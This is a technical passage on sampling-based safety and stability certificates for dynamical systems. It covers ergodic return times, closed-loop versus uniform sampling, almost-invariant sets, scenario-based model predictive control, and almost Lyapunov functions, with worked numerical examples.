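For an unlimited horizon, Tε gives nothing, and ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages in dynamical systems, explains why. A measure-preserving system is ergodic if its state space does not split into two parts of positive measure that trajectories never cross between. For such a system, Kac's lemma gives the average time between visits to W. A trajectory that starts in W, at a point drawn from μ restricted to W, takes on average

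1/μ(W)

steps to return, as *Kac's Lemma and countable generators for actions of countable groups* (2024) sets out. If μ(W) is 0.001, the average return takes 1,000 steps.

*Entry and Return times distribution* (2013) distinguishes this return time from the entry time, the time a trajectory starting anywhere takes to reach W. Safety depends on the entry time. The Tε bound implies that the average entry time is at least about 1/(2ε), or 500 steps for ε = 0.001, because the chance of having entered W grows by at most ε per step. The average can be far longer than Kac's figure if visits to W come in clusters with long gaps between clusters.

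Almost every trajectory still enters W eventually, however small W is. Let E be the set of states whose trajectories never enter W. The next state of any trajectory in E is also in E, so E is contained in the set of states that f sends into E. These two sets have the same measure because f preserves μ, so E is invariant apart from a set of measure zero. By ergodicity, μ(E) is therefore 0 or 1. E contains no state of W, and W has positive measure, so μ(E) = 0. A finite number of samples always leaves ε above 0, so a scenario bound alone cannot rule out eventual entry into W.

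In a variation on the circle example, a point moves around a circle of circumference 1 by 0.618… at each step (the golden ratio minus 1, an irrational number). An arc of length 0.00001 is faulty, and f sends every state in it to a separate unsafe state. B is 0 on the circle and 1 at the unsafe state, so the one-step condition fails only on the faulty arc, which uniform samples are as likely to miss as the hole in the interval. From a uniformly random start, the chance of becoming unsafe within 1,000 steps is exactly 1%, so the system is fairly safe for short missions. But the rotation spreads each trajectory's states so evenly that every trajectory reaches the arc within 122,000 steps.

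If the system is not ergodic, the chance of ever visiting W can lie anywhere between μ(W) and 1. Báez-Duarte's *On the spatial mean of the Poincaré cycle* generalizes Kac's lemma to this case, assuming that f is invertible. Let I be the smallest invariant set that contains W. Then the average return time is μ(I)/μ(W), and a trajectory whose initial state is drawn from μ has probability μ(I) of ever visiting W. For example, consider a disc of radius 1 that turns about its center by an irrational fraction of a full turn at each step. Let W be a spot of radius 0.01, centered at a distance of 0.5 from the disc's center. W covers 0.01% of the disc, and I is the ring between radii 0.49 and 0.51, which covers 2%. So 2% of trajectories enter W, returning every 200 steps on average, and the rest never do. The engineer must know the position of W to calculate the 2%.

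### Dimension and the region near an equilibrium

Stable systems spend most of their time near the equilibrium, but uniform samples in high dimensions almost never land there. In n dimensions, the inner ball with half the radius contains (1/2)ⁿ of the full ball's volume. For n = 10, this is 1/1,024, or just under 0.1%.

Suppose X is a ten-dimensional ball centered at the equilibrium, and uniform sampling bounds the violation probability by ε = 0.001. This bound still holds even if the one-step condition fails everywhere in the inner ball of half the radius, which contains less than 0.1% of the volume. If the closed loop multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by 0.9 at each step, every trajectory is inside the inner ball after at most seven steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, at least 993 of the states therefore lie where the bound gives no information. Of 2,995 uniform samples, about three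 land in the inner ball on average, and there is a 5% chance that none do.

This region shrinks slowly as ε decreases. The radius of the ball that contains a share ε of the volume is ε^(1/10) times the full radius, or 0.50 times for ε = 0.001, 0.25 times for 10⁻⁶ and 0.1 times for 10⁻¹⁰.

In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) use the same radius to turn a violation bound into a statement about every state outside a ball around the equilibrium. They assume that trajectories starting close together stay close together, and that V and the dynamics have bounded slopes. They sample trajectories with uniformly drawn starting points. To shrink the excluded ball to radius ζ in dimension p, their theorem requires a number of trajectories proportional to ζ^(−2p). In ten dimensions, halving the radius multiplies that number by 2²⁰, or about a million. Boffi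 and colleagues say this exponential dependence on dimension is unavoidable without further structure.

These figures depend on sampling uniformly by volume. An engineer who knows where the equilibrium is can choose a μ that samples more heavily near it. Suppose the map halves all ten coordinates and trajectories start uniformly in the outer shell, between radius 0.5 and 1. If μ draws a random direction and a log-uniform radius between 2⁻²⁰ and 1, every halving of the radius gets an equal share of the samples. The ratio C_t is then about 139 at every time up to t = 19, whereas under uniform sampling it is about 1,024ᵗ. Bounding the chance of visiting W before T = 20 by 1% takes about 3.8 million samples of a fixed candidate with the logarithmic μ, and more than 10⁶⁰ samples of the same candidate with the uniform one.

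Real closed-loop systems rarely contract equally in all directions, so a guess about where trajectories go can be badly wrong. The alternative is to sample states from closed-loop trajectories.

### Uniform samples and closed-loop samples

To sample from the closed loop, the engineer draws a start from μ0 and a time t uniformly from 0 to T − 1, runs the system for t steps, and records x(t) and its successor. Repeating this with a new start each time gives independent samples. Their distribution is the average of μ0, μ_1, …, μ_{T−1}, and with this average as the sampling measure μ, the sum in the trajectory bound simplifies:

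μ0(W) + μ_1(W) + … + μ_{T−1}(W) = Tμ(W) ≤ Tε.

Closed-loop sampling achieves the bound Tε for any f, including contracting maps and maps that collapse the state set to a point. The engineer does not need to know any density ratio.

Bounding each step separately would lose much of this gain. The average gives each μ_t weight 1/T, so in general a single step satisfies only C_t ≤ T, and adding T such terms gives T²ε. Xie and Jiang (2020) found the same kind of gap in reinforcement learning in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*. Even in a simple system with no choice of actions, ratios computed step by step can be looser than a ratio for the time-averaged distribution by a factor equal to the effective horizon.

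In the interval with the hole, every trajectory is in the hole at exactly one of its first 18 states. With T = 18, a closed-loop sample therefore lands in the hole with probability 1/18. The chance that 100 such samples all miss the hole is 0.3%, compared with 97% for 2,995 uniform samples.

This gain requires running the system for up to T steps of simulation or experiment per sample, while a uniform sample takes one step from a state that the engineer sets directly. Keeping all the states of each run would waste less effort, but the samples would no longer be independent. An engineer who already runs the system for T steps may do better to treat the whole trajectory as one sample, which removes the factor T. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) observe in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* that this requires only access to realistic runs of the system.

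Long horizons also reduce the share of samples that come from early states. If a stable system settles within 20 steps and T is 1,000, then 98% of closed-loop samples come from states close to the equilibrium, where B hardly changes. If only starting states can trigger a fault, and they do so with probability p, the fault has measure p/T under the averaged distribution. The factor T in the bound accounts for this. The problem worsens as T grows without limit, because the averaged distribution tends to a point mass at x\*, where no B can change.

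Uniform sampling still has the advantage that it does not depend on μ0 or the controller. If a gust pushes a vehicle into a state that none of the sampled runs visited, closed-loop samples give no information about that state. Drawing half of the samples uniformly and half from the closed loop combines the benefits of both. A violation probability of at most ε under this mixture implies at most 2ε under each half. This gives a bound of 2Tε for trajectories from μ0 and a bound of 2ε on the fraction of the whole state set where the condition fails.

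Closed-loop samples no longer follow the distribution of states the trajectories visit once the controller changes. Searching for B with the controller fixed avoids this problem, because the averaged distribution depends on μ0 and f, not on B. Many learning methods, however, adjust the controller and the certificate together. A new controller gives a new f, which changes the successor of each state, the violation set and every μ_t for t > 0. According to *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, each update of a learned controller produces a different long-run distribution of states and actions.

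The shift can leave old samples worse than uniform ones. Suppose the retrained controller on the interval steers to 0.3 instead of 0.5, still halving the distance at each step. The old closed loop, with no hole and T = 18, had states near 0.3 only at times 0 and 1, so its averaged density at the point where the new trajectories converge is (1 + 2)/18, a sixth of the uniform density.

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two coverage requirements. Coverage for one controller requires only that the data include the states and actions that controller produces. The ratio of how often the controller produces a state and action to how often they appear in the data approaches 1 when the data come from a similar controller. Coverage for all controllers requires this ratio to be bounded for any controller the learner might end up with, so the data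 must be highly exploratory. An engineer who retrains the controller needs something closer to this stronger requirement, unless they collect new samples for each new controller.

*Lyapunov Density Models* (2022) describes a way to restrict the shift by combining a model of the training data's density with a Lyapunov-style condition. Each level set of the resulting function corresponds to a level of data density, and a controller can keep the system inside any level set it starts in. A controller that does this visits only states and actions where the density is above a chosen threshold c. This rules out visits to unsampled regions but does not by itself bound C_t, because trajectories can still concentrate inside the dense region and drive the density of μ_t far above c.

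Testing each new controller afresh is simpler. The theorem in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) assumes that the controller and its learned certificate stay fixed throughout deployment, and it does not establish stability while either is being updated. With scenario bounds, fresh tests are practical if β is small. At ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, each controller with its candidate B needs 13,809 new closed-loop samples, so 100 rounds of retraining need about 1.4 million. The chance that at least one bad pair passes its test is then at most 100β, or one in 10,000.

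## Guarantees for one step and almost-invariant sets

Even when nothing is known about where trajectories go, the bound μ(W) ≤ ε gives a guarantee about one step from a randomly drawn state. Let S be the set of states with B ≤ 0. A state x in S that leaves S at the next step has B(x) ≤ 0 < B(f(x)), so it belongs to W. Such states therefore have measure at most ε, which makes S an ε-almost-invariant set. Wang and Jungers define the term with the uniform distribution on the constraint set X, the region where the system must stay.

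Here ε is a share of all of X, so a small set S can lose a large share of its own states. Wu, Xue and colleagues account for this by dividing ε by the size of the set, so at most a share ε/μ(S) of the states in S leave at the next step. If S fills 2% of X, then ε = 0.001 allows up to 5% of S to leave.

### Simulated runs and the last observed exit

Wang and Jungers find almost-invariant sets by simulation, without a barrier. Let O_k be the set of states from which the system stays in X for at least k steps. O_0 is X, each O_k contains O_(k+1), and their intersection O_∞ is the largest invariant set in X. A state in O_k leaves O_k at the next step exactly when its trajectory first leaves X at step k + 1. So O_k is ε-almost-invariant if at most a fraction ε of starting states first leave X at step k + 1.

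Their algorithm draws N starting states uniformly from X, runs the system from each, and records when each run first leaves X. It then has to choose k. One choice is the first quiet step, the smallest k for which no run leaves at step k + 1. The chance that the resulting O_k loses a share ε or more at the next step is at most

(1/ε)(1 − ε)ᴺ.

To prove this, Wang and Jungers group the states by the step at which they first leave X. The groups do not overlap, so at most 1/ε of them have measure ε or more. The rule stops wrongly at one of these large groups only if all N samples miss it, which has probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Summing over the large groups gives the factor 1/ε.

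The other choice is t\*, the last exit time observed in any run. The failure probability is then at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, and the theorem covers exits at any later time, not just the next step. The set of states that stay in X for k steps but leave later shrinks as k grows. If its measure is ever at least ε, let k′ be the last k for which this holds. If any sample falls in the set for k′, its run leaves X after step k′, so t\* is greater than k′, and the states that survive to t\* and leave later have measure below ε. The rule fails only if all N samples miss the set for k′, so the bound needs no sum over k.

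| | First quiet step | Last observed exit |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability, at most | (1/ε)(1 − ε)ᴺ | (1 − ε)ᴺ |
| Samples for ε = 0.001, β = 0.05 | 9,899 | 2,995 |
| What has measure at most ε | kept states that leave the kept set at the next step | kept states that ever leave X |

The difference in what the theorems bound determines which states the engineer keeps for the interval with the hole at 0.5, where every trajectory leaves [0, 1] by step 18. With 9,899 samples, there is a 91% chance that none of them starts in the hole. If none does, no run leaves at step 1, so the first quiet step is k = 0 and the engineer keeps all of [0, 1]. This set is almost invariant, since only 0.001% of it leaves at the next step, but all of it has left after 18 steps. Under the last-exit rule, the engineer follows the runs to the end, sees exits as late as step 18, and keeps no states, because none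 survives 18 steps.

The last-exit theorem therefore covers whole trajectories with no time limit. If a start is drawn uniformly from X, the probability that it is a kept state whose trajectory ever leaves is at most ε. The bound has no factor of T because each sample is a whole run, as it is for certificates learned from whole trajectories.

The drawback is that we must observe when each run leaves X, and no simulation can confirm that a run never leaves. Wang and Jungers use a stopping rule that treats a run as staying in X forever once it has lasted for a chosen long horizon and returned to within a chosen tolerance of an earlier state. They prove that if f is continuous and the system is asymptotically stable on X (trajectories converge to an equilibrium and stay near it if they start near it), then exits stop after a finite number of steps. The rule is therefore reasonable for stable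 systems if the horizon is long enough.

It can fail badly for a system that never settles. One example is a point that moves around a circle of circumference 1 by 0.618… at each step, with a faulty arc of length 0.00001. With a horizon of 1,000 steps and a tolerance of 0.001, the algorithm stops at about step 1,000, because by then every surviving run has returned to within 0.0005 of an earlier state. The engineer keeps about 99% of the circle and believes that at most 0.1% will ever leave, but every trajectory reaches the faulty arc within 122,000 steps. The kept set is still almost invariant, because only 0.001% of the circle leaves at any one step.

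In their first numerical example, Wang and Jungers study a stable nonlinear system with two state variables, each of which has to stay between −1 and 1. They simulate 2,995 runs, for ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05, and the last exit occurs at step 3. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of the square consists of states that stay inside for three steps and leave later. When late exits are rare, the last exit time observed depends on which initial states are sampled. For a second system, which has an attractor inside X but is not stable on all of X, they repeat the sampling 1,000 times and obtain values of t\* from 25 to 76, although a grid check shows that O_k hardly changes after step 20.

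These sets have no formula, so an engineer has to run the system from a state for three steps to find out whether it belongs to O_3. Wang and Jungers add a second phase that uses many short runs to approximate O_3 with an explicit set. They label a reference collection of states as inside or outside O_3, and class a new state as inside only if its nearest inside neighbor is closer than its nearest outside neighbor by some margin. To set the margin, they draw fresh states, measure the distance from each to the nearest reference state with the same label, and take the largest. With 4,800 fresh states, the states in the explicit set but not in O_3 make up at most 0.1% of X, except with a probability of about 0.8%. Together, the two errors mean that at most 0.2% of X consists of states that are in the explicit set and ever leave X.

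Wang and Jungers repeat this test, adding the fresh states to the reference collection each time, until the margin is small enough. Each round has its own 0.8% chance of failure, so the confidence falls slightly with each round.

### One step with random disturbances

In many systems, random disturbances mean that the same state can lead to either a safe or an unsafe successor. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considers x(t+1) = f(x(t), d(t)), where the disturbances d(t) are independent draws from one distribution and the engineer knows neither f nor that distribution. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a label for claims that hold up to a small error with high confidence. The paper guarantees, with confidence 1 − β over the dataset, that if the procedure accepts, then from at least a fraction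 1 − α₁ of the safe states, the system is still safe one step later with probability at least 1 − α₂.

The procedure draws N pairs, each consisting of a uniformly drawn safe state and one disturbance, and observes the successor. It then looks for a barrier h, with the signs reversed from B: h is a polynomial that is never negative on the safe set and a fixed negative constant outside it, and h(f(x, d)) has to be at least γh(x), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. A scenario program imposes this at the N pairs with a slack variable, and the procedure accepts if the slack is 0. With m coefficients in h, the required number of samples is

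N ≥ (2/(α₁α₂))(ln(1/β) + m + 1).

This is the usual scenario formula with ε = α₁α₂ and d = m + 1. By the scenario theorem, the condition fails for a random pair with probability at most α₁α₂. Let p(x) be the probability, over a new disturbance, that the condition fails at x. The average of p over the safe set is at most α₁α₂, so by Markov's inequality p(x) is α₂ or more on a share of at most α₁α₂/α₂ = α₁ of the states.

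The average does not determine how the risk is spread across states. With α₁ = α₂ = 0.05, the bound on the average is 0.0025. An average of 0.0025 could come from 5% of the states each failing 5% of the time, or from 0.25% of the states failing every time, with no failures from the other states in either case.

For these values and β = 10⁻⁶, a system with two state variables and m = 4 needs 15,053 samples, and one with seven variables and m = 128 needs 114,253. Wu, Wagner and colleagues also give a version for barriers that are not linear in their coefficients, such as some neural networks. This version uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of functions is, and would need about 127,200 samples for the two-variable case.

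The barrier is unnecessary in this program. If all coefficients are 0, h is 0 on the safe set and satisfies the condition at every sampled pair whose successor is safe. If any successor is unsafe, no choice of coefficients can reduce the slack to 0. So the procedure accepts exactly when all N sampled successors are safe. An engineer can check that directly, without fitting any coefficients, so 5,520 samples give the same guarantee whatever the number of state variables.

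When states are hard to sample, drawing several disturbances for each one gives a stronger result. With 1,000 states and one disturbance each, Wu, Wagner and colleagues guarantee that 80% of the states stay safe for one step with probability at least 0.80. With ten disturbances per state, the guaranteed probability rises to 0.96 for the same share of states.

They also correct a theorem that two of them, Bai Xue and Arvind Easwaran, published with other colleagues in 2020. The 2020 theorem made a nested claim about starting states and times, instead of states and disturbances. Its proof applied the scenario bound once to the states and once to the times, but it used the same sampled times for both, so the times were not independent of the result they were used to check. The new proof applies the scenario bound only once. It obtains the inner layer from Markov's inequality and, when there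 are several disturbances per state, from new disturbances that are independent of the dataset.

### Repeating the guarantee

Wu, Wagner and colleagues write that their guarantee "can be applied recursively at each time step" to give assurances over longer horizons. Whether this works depends on which of the guarantee's two probabilities an engineer tries to carry from one step to the next.

A one-step bound on the probability over disturbances extends to multiple steps if it holds at every state the system reaches, because the disturbance at time t is independent of everything that determined x(t). So if the chance of leaving the safe set in one step is at most α₂ from every safe state, the chance of staying in it for T steps is at least (1 − α₂)ᵀ. For α₂ = 0.05, this lower bound is about 60% for 10 steps and 0.6% for 100 steps. For α₂ = 0.0001, it is about 90% for 1,000 steps.

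The share of states gives a probability only for a state drawn uniformly from the safe set, so it does not apply to x(1), which is determined by f and the first disturbance. The one-step guarantee keeps x(1) inside the safe set with high probability, but x(1) may still fall in the exceptional share α₁.

A noisy version of the interval example, with the same safe set and hole, shows how much this can matter. From any safe state outside the hole, the system jumps to a random point in the hole, and from the hole it goes to the unsafe state 2. With 15,053 samples, there is an 86% chance that none of the sampled states lies in the hole, in which case every sampled successor is safe and the procedure accepts. The guarantee it gives is true, since 99.999% of safe states are certain to have a safe successor. Recursively applying the bound of 0.0025 on the chance of failure for a random pair would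 suggest at least a 99.5% chance of being safe after two steps, but the actual chance is 0.

The recursion would be valid if the state at every step had the sampling distribution. In general, its error depends on the density ratios C_t, which the one-step data do not determine. In this example, C_1 is 100,000.

Wu, Xue and colleagues make the same claim for systems without disturbances, where it fails. They argue that the guarantee can be reused whenever the state lies in the certified set, because their sampling measure is a fixed reference and not the distribution of the actual state. Such a guarantee bounds only the share of states in the set that leave at the next step. A deterministic system either always or never leaves from a given state, so this share is not a probability that can be carried from one step to the next. In the original interval example, 0.001% of the states leave at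 the next step. Recursion would put the chance of leaving within 18 steps at about 0.02%, but the true chance is 100%.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues also have a method that bounds, separately for each state, the chance of leaving the safe set at the next step. It uses a function h that is non-negative on the safe set, is at least 1 outside it, and rises by at most λ per step on average over the disturbances. The bound from a state x is then h(x) + λ. If this condition held at every safe state, the chance of leaving within T steps would be at most h(x(0)) + λT, because the average of h can rise by at most λ at each step until the system leaves. The sampled version establishes the condition only for a share of states, so it doesn't give this T-step bound. In one example with two state variables, the method gives a one-step safety probability of about 0.99 at every state, using 3,764 states with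 1,357 disturbances each. If a trajectory reaches a state where the condition fails, its actual probability of staying safe at the next step may be much lower.

An engineer can avoid the problem by testing the state that the system has reached. If a simulator can restart from x(t), the engineer draws M new disturbances there and continues only if all M successors are safe. The M simulated disturbances and the real one have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the only one of the M + 1 that leads to an unsafe state. The probability that the test passes and the next state is unsafe is therefore at most 1/(M + 1) at every step, whatever state the system is in. Over T steps, the total risk is at most T/(M + 1). The test uses TM simulated disturbances in total, so bounding the risk over 100 steps by 1% takes 9,999 per step and about a million in all.

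### Drawing new disturbances at every visited state

A controller can use the same idea to choose its inputs. In model predictive control, the controller plans inputs over a short horizon, applies only the first, measures the new state and plans again. *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues, 2013) uses the idea this way for linear systems with random disturbances and random coefficients. At each time step, the controller draws K new scenarios (simulated sequences of disturbances) and finds inputs that keep the system inside a convex constraint set X in all K scenarios.

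At any state x(t), the probability that the next state violates the constraint, averaged over the draw of the scenarios, is at most

ρ/(K + 1).

The support rank ρ limits how many of the sampled constraints on the next state can determine the plan. It is at most the number of inputs, regardless of the number of state variables or the length of the planning horizon. The argument is similar to the one for the test with M disturbances. If we add the real disturbance to the K simulated ones, each of the K + 1 is equally likely to be the real one. The real one can break the constraint only if including it in the program would have changed the plan, and at most ρ of the K + 1 can change it.

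Because this holds at every state, the controller does not need to know the distribution of x(t). Schildbach and colleagues prove that the expected share of steps with a violation is at most ε over any number of steps T, provided that K ≥ ρ/ε − 1. They also prove that the share of violations in a single infinitely long run is at most ε with probability 1. In their simulation of a system with two inputs, K = 19 gives a bound of 10%, and violations occurred in 9.87% of 10,000 steps. For the same target, earlier scenario controllers needed about 400 scenarios per step and violated the constraint only about 0.05% of the time, far less often than the target allowed.

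A bound on the average number of violations suits constraints that a system may occasionally break. Schildbach and colleagues give building temperature and wind turbine blade stress as examples. For a constraint that must never fail, the probability of at least one violation in T steps is at most Tε, as is the expected number of violations. With two inputs, using this bound to keep that probability at or below 1% over 1,000 steps requires ε = 0.00001 and 199,999 scenarios at every step.

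The theorem also assumes that the program has a solution at every step, including after a violation. Schildbach and colleagues suggest softening the constraints where this is in doubt. The controller must also be able to simulate the system from its current state, which requires a model of how disturbances affect the motion. The engineer in the black-box setting does not have such a model.

do Nascimento, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2024), in *Probabilistically safe controllers based on control barrier functions*, replace the constraint set with a barrier condition and keep the same average bound. In their simulation, four drones swap positions without colliding. The support rank is 6, so ε = 0.05 requires 119 scenarios per step. To check the bound, they set ε = 0.1, which requires 59 scenarios, and simulated 100 flights of 90 steps. The average share of steps with a collision stayed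 below 0.1.

They also give a bound for the next step alone, which holds with confidence 1 − β at each state. They compare it with a method by Cosner and colleagues that bounds the probability of leaving the safe set at any time during a run. For one step from a state near the edge of the safe set, the scenario bound is 0.1 and Cosner and colleagues' bound is 0.99. The comparison favors the scenario method because its bound covers only one step, while the other method addresses whole runs.

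A guarantee on the average is weak for drones, because one collision ends the flight. With ε = 0.1, the theorem allows collisions at an expected nine steps of a 90-step flight. To keep the probability of any collision during the flight below 1%, the theorem requires 53,999 scenarios at every step.

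## Smooth systems and almost Lyapunov functions

If the dynamics are smooth, an engineer can sometimes use the scenario bound to draw conclusions about whole trajectories without running new simulations at every step. In a smooth system, the certificate cannot fail only at an isolated state, so a bound on the size of W also limits how badly the certificate can fail anywhere.

In their paper on almost Lyapunov functions, Liu and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about whole trajectories of continuous-time systems dx/dt = f(x) with an equilibrium at 0. The one-step condition is V̇(x) < −aV(x), where V̇(x) is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory through x, and the engineer chooses the decay rate a > 0. W therefore contains the states where V rises and those where it falls too slowly.

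The simplest argument from smoothness uses a ball. Suppose that V̇ has Lipschitz constant α on a region where V ≥ c1. If V̇ ≥ 0 at some state x, then V̇ ≥ −ac1 at every state of the region within distance ac1/α of x. Since −ac1 ≥ −aV, all those states belong to W. So if W is too small to contain a ball of radius ac1/α, V falls everywhere in the region, except possibly in a thin layer at its edge. Methods that combine dense grids with Lipschitz constants are used to reach a similar conclusion. The theorem goes further by allowing V to rise in places.

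### The theorem

Let D be the set of states with c1 ≤ V(x) ≤ c2, where 0 < c1 < c2, and suppose that D is closed and bounded. Let n be the number of state variables. The theorem assumes that:

- f and the gradient of V are Lipschitz on D;
- f is not 0 anywhere in D;
- the largest value b of V̇ in D is less than ac1;
- every connected piece of W in D has volume at most v, where v is below a threshold v̄ that depends on f, V and a.

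Then there are constants g and h such that every trajectory starting in D with

V < c2 − hv^(1/n) − gv

keeps V ≤ c2 forever. After some finite time it also satisfies, from then on,

V ≤ c1 + hv^(1/n) + gv.

This result holds for every starting state in the stated range, has no time limit, and assumes no initial distribution. If all unsafe states have V > c2, none of these trajectories becomes unsafe. When v comes from a scenario bound, the only probability left in the statement is β, the chance that the bound is false.

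The theorem limits the volume of each connected piece of W, but not the number of pieces. A scenario bound limits their total volume, which is more than the theorem requires. Liu and colleagues also point out that their conditions involve only bounds on f and V. Finite-step Lyapunov functions, which may rise temporarily if they fall over a longer interval, require tracing trajectories over that interval.

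### Why a small set limits the growth of V

The proof follows a trajectory through W and bounds how long it can stay where V is not falling fast enough. Choose a number η between 0 and 1, and call a stretch of the trajectory "slow" while V̇ ≥ −ηaV. V can rise only during a slow stretch. By an argument like the one for the ball, every state of D within distance

γ = (1 − η)ac1 / (α + ηaM)

of a state on a slow stretch lies in W, where M is the steepest slope of V in D. The constant α is ML + M′s_max. Here L and M′ are the Lipschitz constants of f and of the gradient of V, and s_max is the highest speed, meaning the largest length of f(x) in D.

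Suppose a flat disk of radius γ moves with the state, perpendicular to the direction of motion. In n dimensions this disk is an (n − 1)-dimensional ball, and A is its volume. During a slow stretch, the disk sweeps out a tube that lies inside one connected piece of W. If the tube does not overlap itself, its volume is A times the length of the path. That volume is at most v, so the path's length is at most v/A. If s_min > 0 is the lowest speed in D, the stretch lasts at most v/(A·s_min).

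A trajectory that circled inside W could sweep the same volume repeatedly and stay much longer. Liu and colleagues exclude this by showing that a trajectory's curvature is at most L/s_min. It must therefore travel almost the full circumference of a circle of radius s_min/L before a thin tube around it can meet itself. If v is below the threshold, a tube around a path that long cannot fit in W.

The remaining question is how much V can change in such a short time. A complete slow stretch begins and ends with V̇ = −ηaV, which is at most −ηac1. Between those moments V̇ can change by at most α·s_max per unit of time. During a stretch of duration τ, it can therefore climb for the first half and must come down again in the second. Integrating this triangular profile gives

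change in V ≤ ¼α·s_max·τ² − ηac1·τ,

which is negative whenever τ < 4ηac1/(α·s_max). V may rise in the middle of the stretch, but it loses more on the way in and out. For longer stretches the bound V̇ ≤ b cuts off the top of the triangle, and the loss still exceeds the gain as long as b < ηac1 and v is below the threshold.

A trajectory may cross many pieces of W, and V is lower after each complete crossing. But a slow stretch already under way at time 0 can raise V by at most gv/2, where g = b/(A·s_min), and so can one that is unfinished when the trajectory is observed. Together they account for the margin gv. The other margin, hv^(1/n), is M times the radius of a ball of volume v. It keeps the tube inside D, since the constants hold only there.

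### What each assumption prevents

Without Lipschitz continuity, one state can behave differently from all its neighbors, so no ball or tube surrounds it. In the example of the interval with the hole at 0.5, f is not Lipschitz because it jumps at the edges of the hole. That system also moves in discrete steps, so a state can land in W without crossing the states around it, and there is no tube to measure. The tube argument therefore fails even for smooth maps in discrete time, but the ball argument still works with the Lipschitz constant of B(f(x)) − B(x) in place of α.

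The assumption that f is never 0 in D excludes extra equilibria. A trajectory that starts at an equilibrium stays there and sweeps out no volume, so it can remain forever in a tiny W around that point. Liu and colleagues use this case to show that the assumption is essential. In one dimension with V(x) = (x − 0.5)², the assumption rules out any growth of V. V grows only where f points away from 0.5, and a continuous f cannot switch from pointing toward 0.5 to pointing away from it without passing through 0.

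Since f is 0 at the intended equilibrium, D has to exclude a neighborhood of it. The theorem therefore gives no information about the region deep inside the level c1, where the hole at 0.5 lies. The positive level c1 also guarantees that V falls by at least ac1 per unit of time outside W, which compensates for the growth inside W.

The assumption b < ac1 limits how fast V can grow in W. It is unnecessary if v is small enough, because the triangular bound is negative for short stretches whatever b is, but it allows a larger W. Liu and colleagues mention that they studied a version without a known b but have not found an example to which it applies.

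### A bad spot in a spiral

Their numerical example is a system with two state variables whose trajectories spiral in toward the origin, turning at 2 radians per unit of time. Outside a disk of radius 0.01 centered at (0.8, 0), the distance to the origin shrinks exponentially at rate 1, so V(x) = |x|² satisfies V̇ = −2V. Inside the disk, the inward motion weakens toward the center, where the motion is slightly outward.

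Liu and colleagues take D to be the ring 0.7 ≤ |x| ≤ 1, so that c1 = 0.49 and c2 = 1, and set a = 2. W is then the whole spot, with an area of 0.000314. The constants are as follows:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Lowest and highest speed in D | 1.4 and 2.24 |
| Lipschitz constant L of f | 90.78 |
| Lipschitz constant α of V̇ | about 186 |
| Largest growth rate b | 0.0128, against ac1 = 0.98 |
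| Tube radius γ, with η = 0.6 | about 0.0021 |
| Threshold v̄ for the area of W | 0.000386 |

The spot is smaller than the threshold, so the theorem applies. The margin gv is about 0.0007. The general formula for the other margin gives 0.02, but Liu and colleagues use Mγ, about 0.0042, which also keeps the tube inside D. Trajectories that start with V below about 0.995 end up within about 0.704 of the origin. There the system is an undisturbed spiral, so they converge to the origin.

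The ball argument alone would not have been enough, because its radius ac1/α is about 0.0053, which requires W to have an area below 0.000087. The theorem allows more than four times that area. Here, though, V rises only within about 0.0001 of the center of the spot, and a trajectory passing straight through the center still loses about half as much V as it would without the spot. Liu and colleagues call their threshold rather conservative, since the tube radius is only about a fifth of the spot's radius. An earlier theorem that two of them published with Ying in 2014 needs no lower bound on the speed, but its threshold is so small that they could not construct an example in which V grows anywhere.

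The theorem is hard to apply when f is unknown, because it requires a Lipschitz constant that is hard to estimate from samples. Outside the spot the system is linear, with a Lipschitz constant of √5 (about 2.24), and the value of 90.78 comes entirely from the spot. An engineer whose samples miss the spot would therefore estimate a constant about forty times too small and compute a threshold that is far too permissive. The constant has to come from knowledge of the physics, such as a limit on how abruptly forces can change.

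Liu and Liberzon (2019), in *On Almost Lyapunov Functions for Systems with Inputs*, replace the condition on the volume of W with a limit on how long any trajectory can stay in W. If that time is short enough compared with how fast V̇ can change, the system is exponentially stable, whatever inputs act on it. Their example is a similar spiral with a bad spot of radius 0.1 and a disturbance. V can now grow within a third of that radius. The spot spans about 0.25 radians as seen from the origin, so every trajectory leaves it within about 0.125 time units, which is less than the 0.131 the theorem allows.

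This spot's area is a hundred times larger than in the first example, but the engineer has to know the shape of W and how trajectories cross it. Liu and Liberzon write that there is generally no systematic way to prove such a time limit, so the volume theorem suits a scenario bound better.

### From a violation probability to a volume and a radius

If μ is uniform on a region X that contains D, then μ(W) ≤ ε means that the volume of W is at most ε·vol(X). This bound can serve as v, provided that each sample was checked for V̇ < −aV and not merely V̇ < 0. For another sampling measure, the engineer needs a lower bound on its density. If μ(A) ≥ p·vol(A) for every set A in D, then the volume of W is at most ε/p. Trajectory bounds instead require that μ_t is nowhere much denser than μ.

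Closed-loop sampling fails this requirement if trajectories never enter some part of D, because p is 0 there. Mixing in uniform samples gives p a positive lower bound.

The volume v then determines a radius. A ball of volume v in n dimensions has radius

r = (v/χ)^(1/n),

where χ is the volume of the unit ball. No ball with a larger radius fits inside W. Every state at least r from the edge of D therefore has a state that satisfies the one-step condition within a distance of r, or arbitrarily little more. This also provides a bound on b, which the samples do not measure because the largest growth may occur at states they missed. At a state whose nearest good neighbor is at distance r, V̇ is at most αr − ac1. If αr is less than 2ac1, then b < ac1 follows, at least away from the edge.

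The n-th root weakens the result as the dimension grows. Suppose X is a ball of radius 1, so that r = ε^(1/n), and the candidate V is fixed in advance with β = 10⁻⁶:

| State variables n | Radius r for ε = 0.001 | Samples needed for r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 1,375 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 138,000 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 13.8 million |
| 10 | 0.50 | 138 billion |

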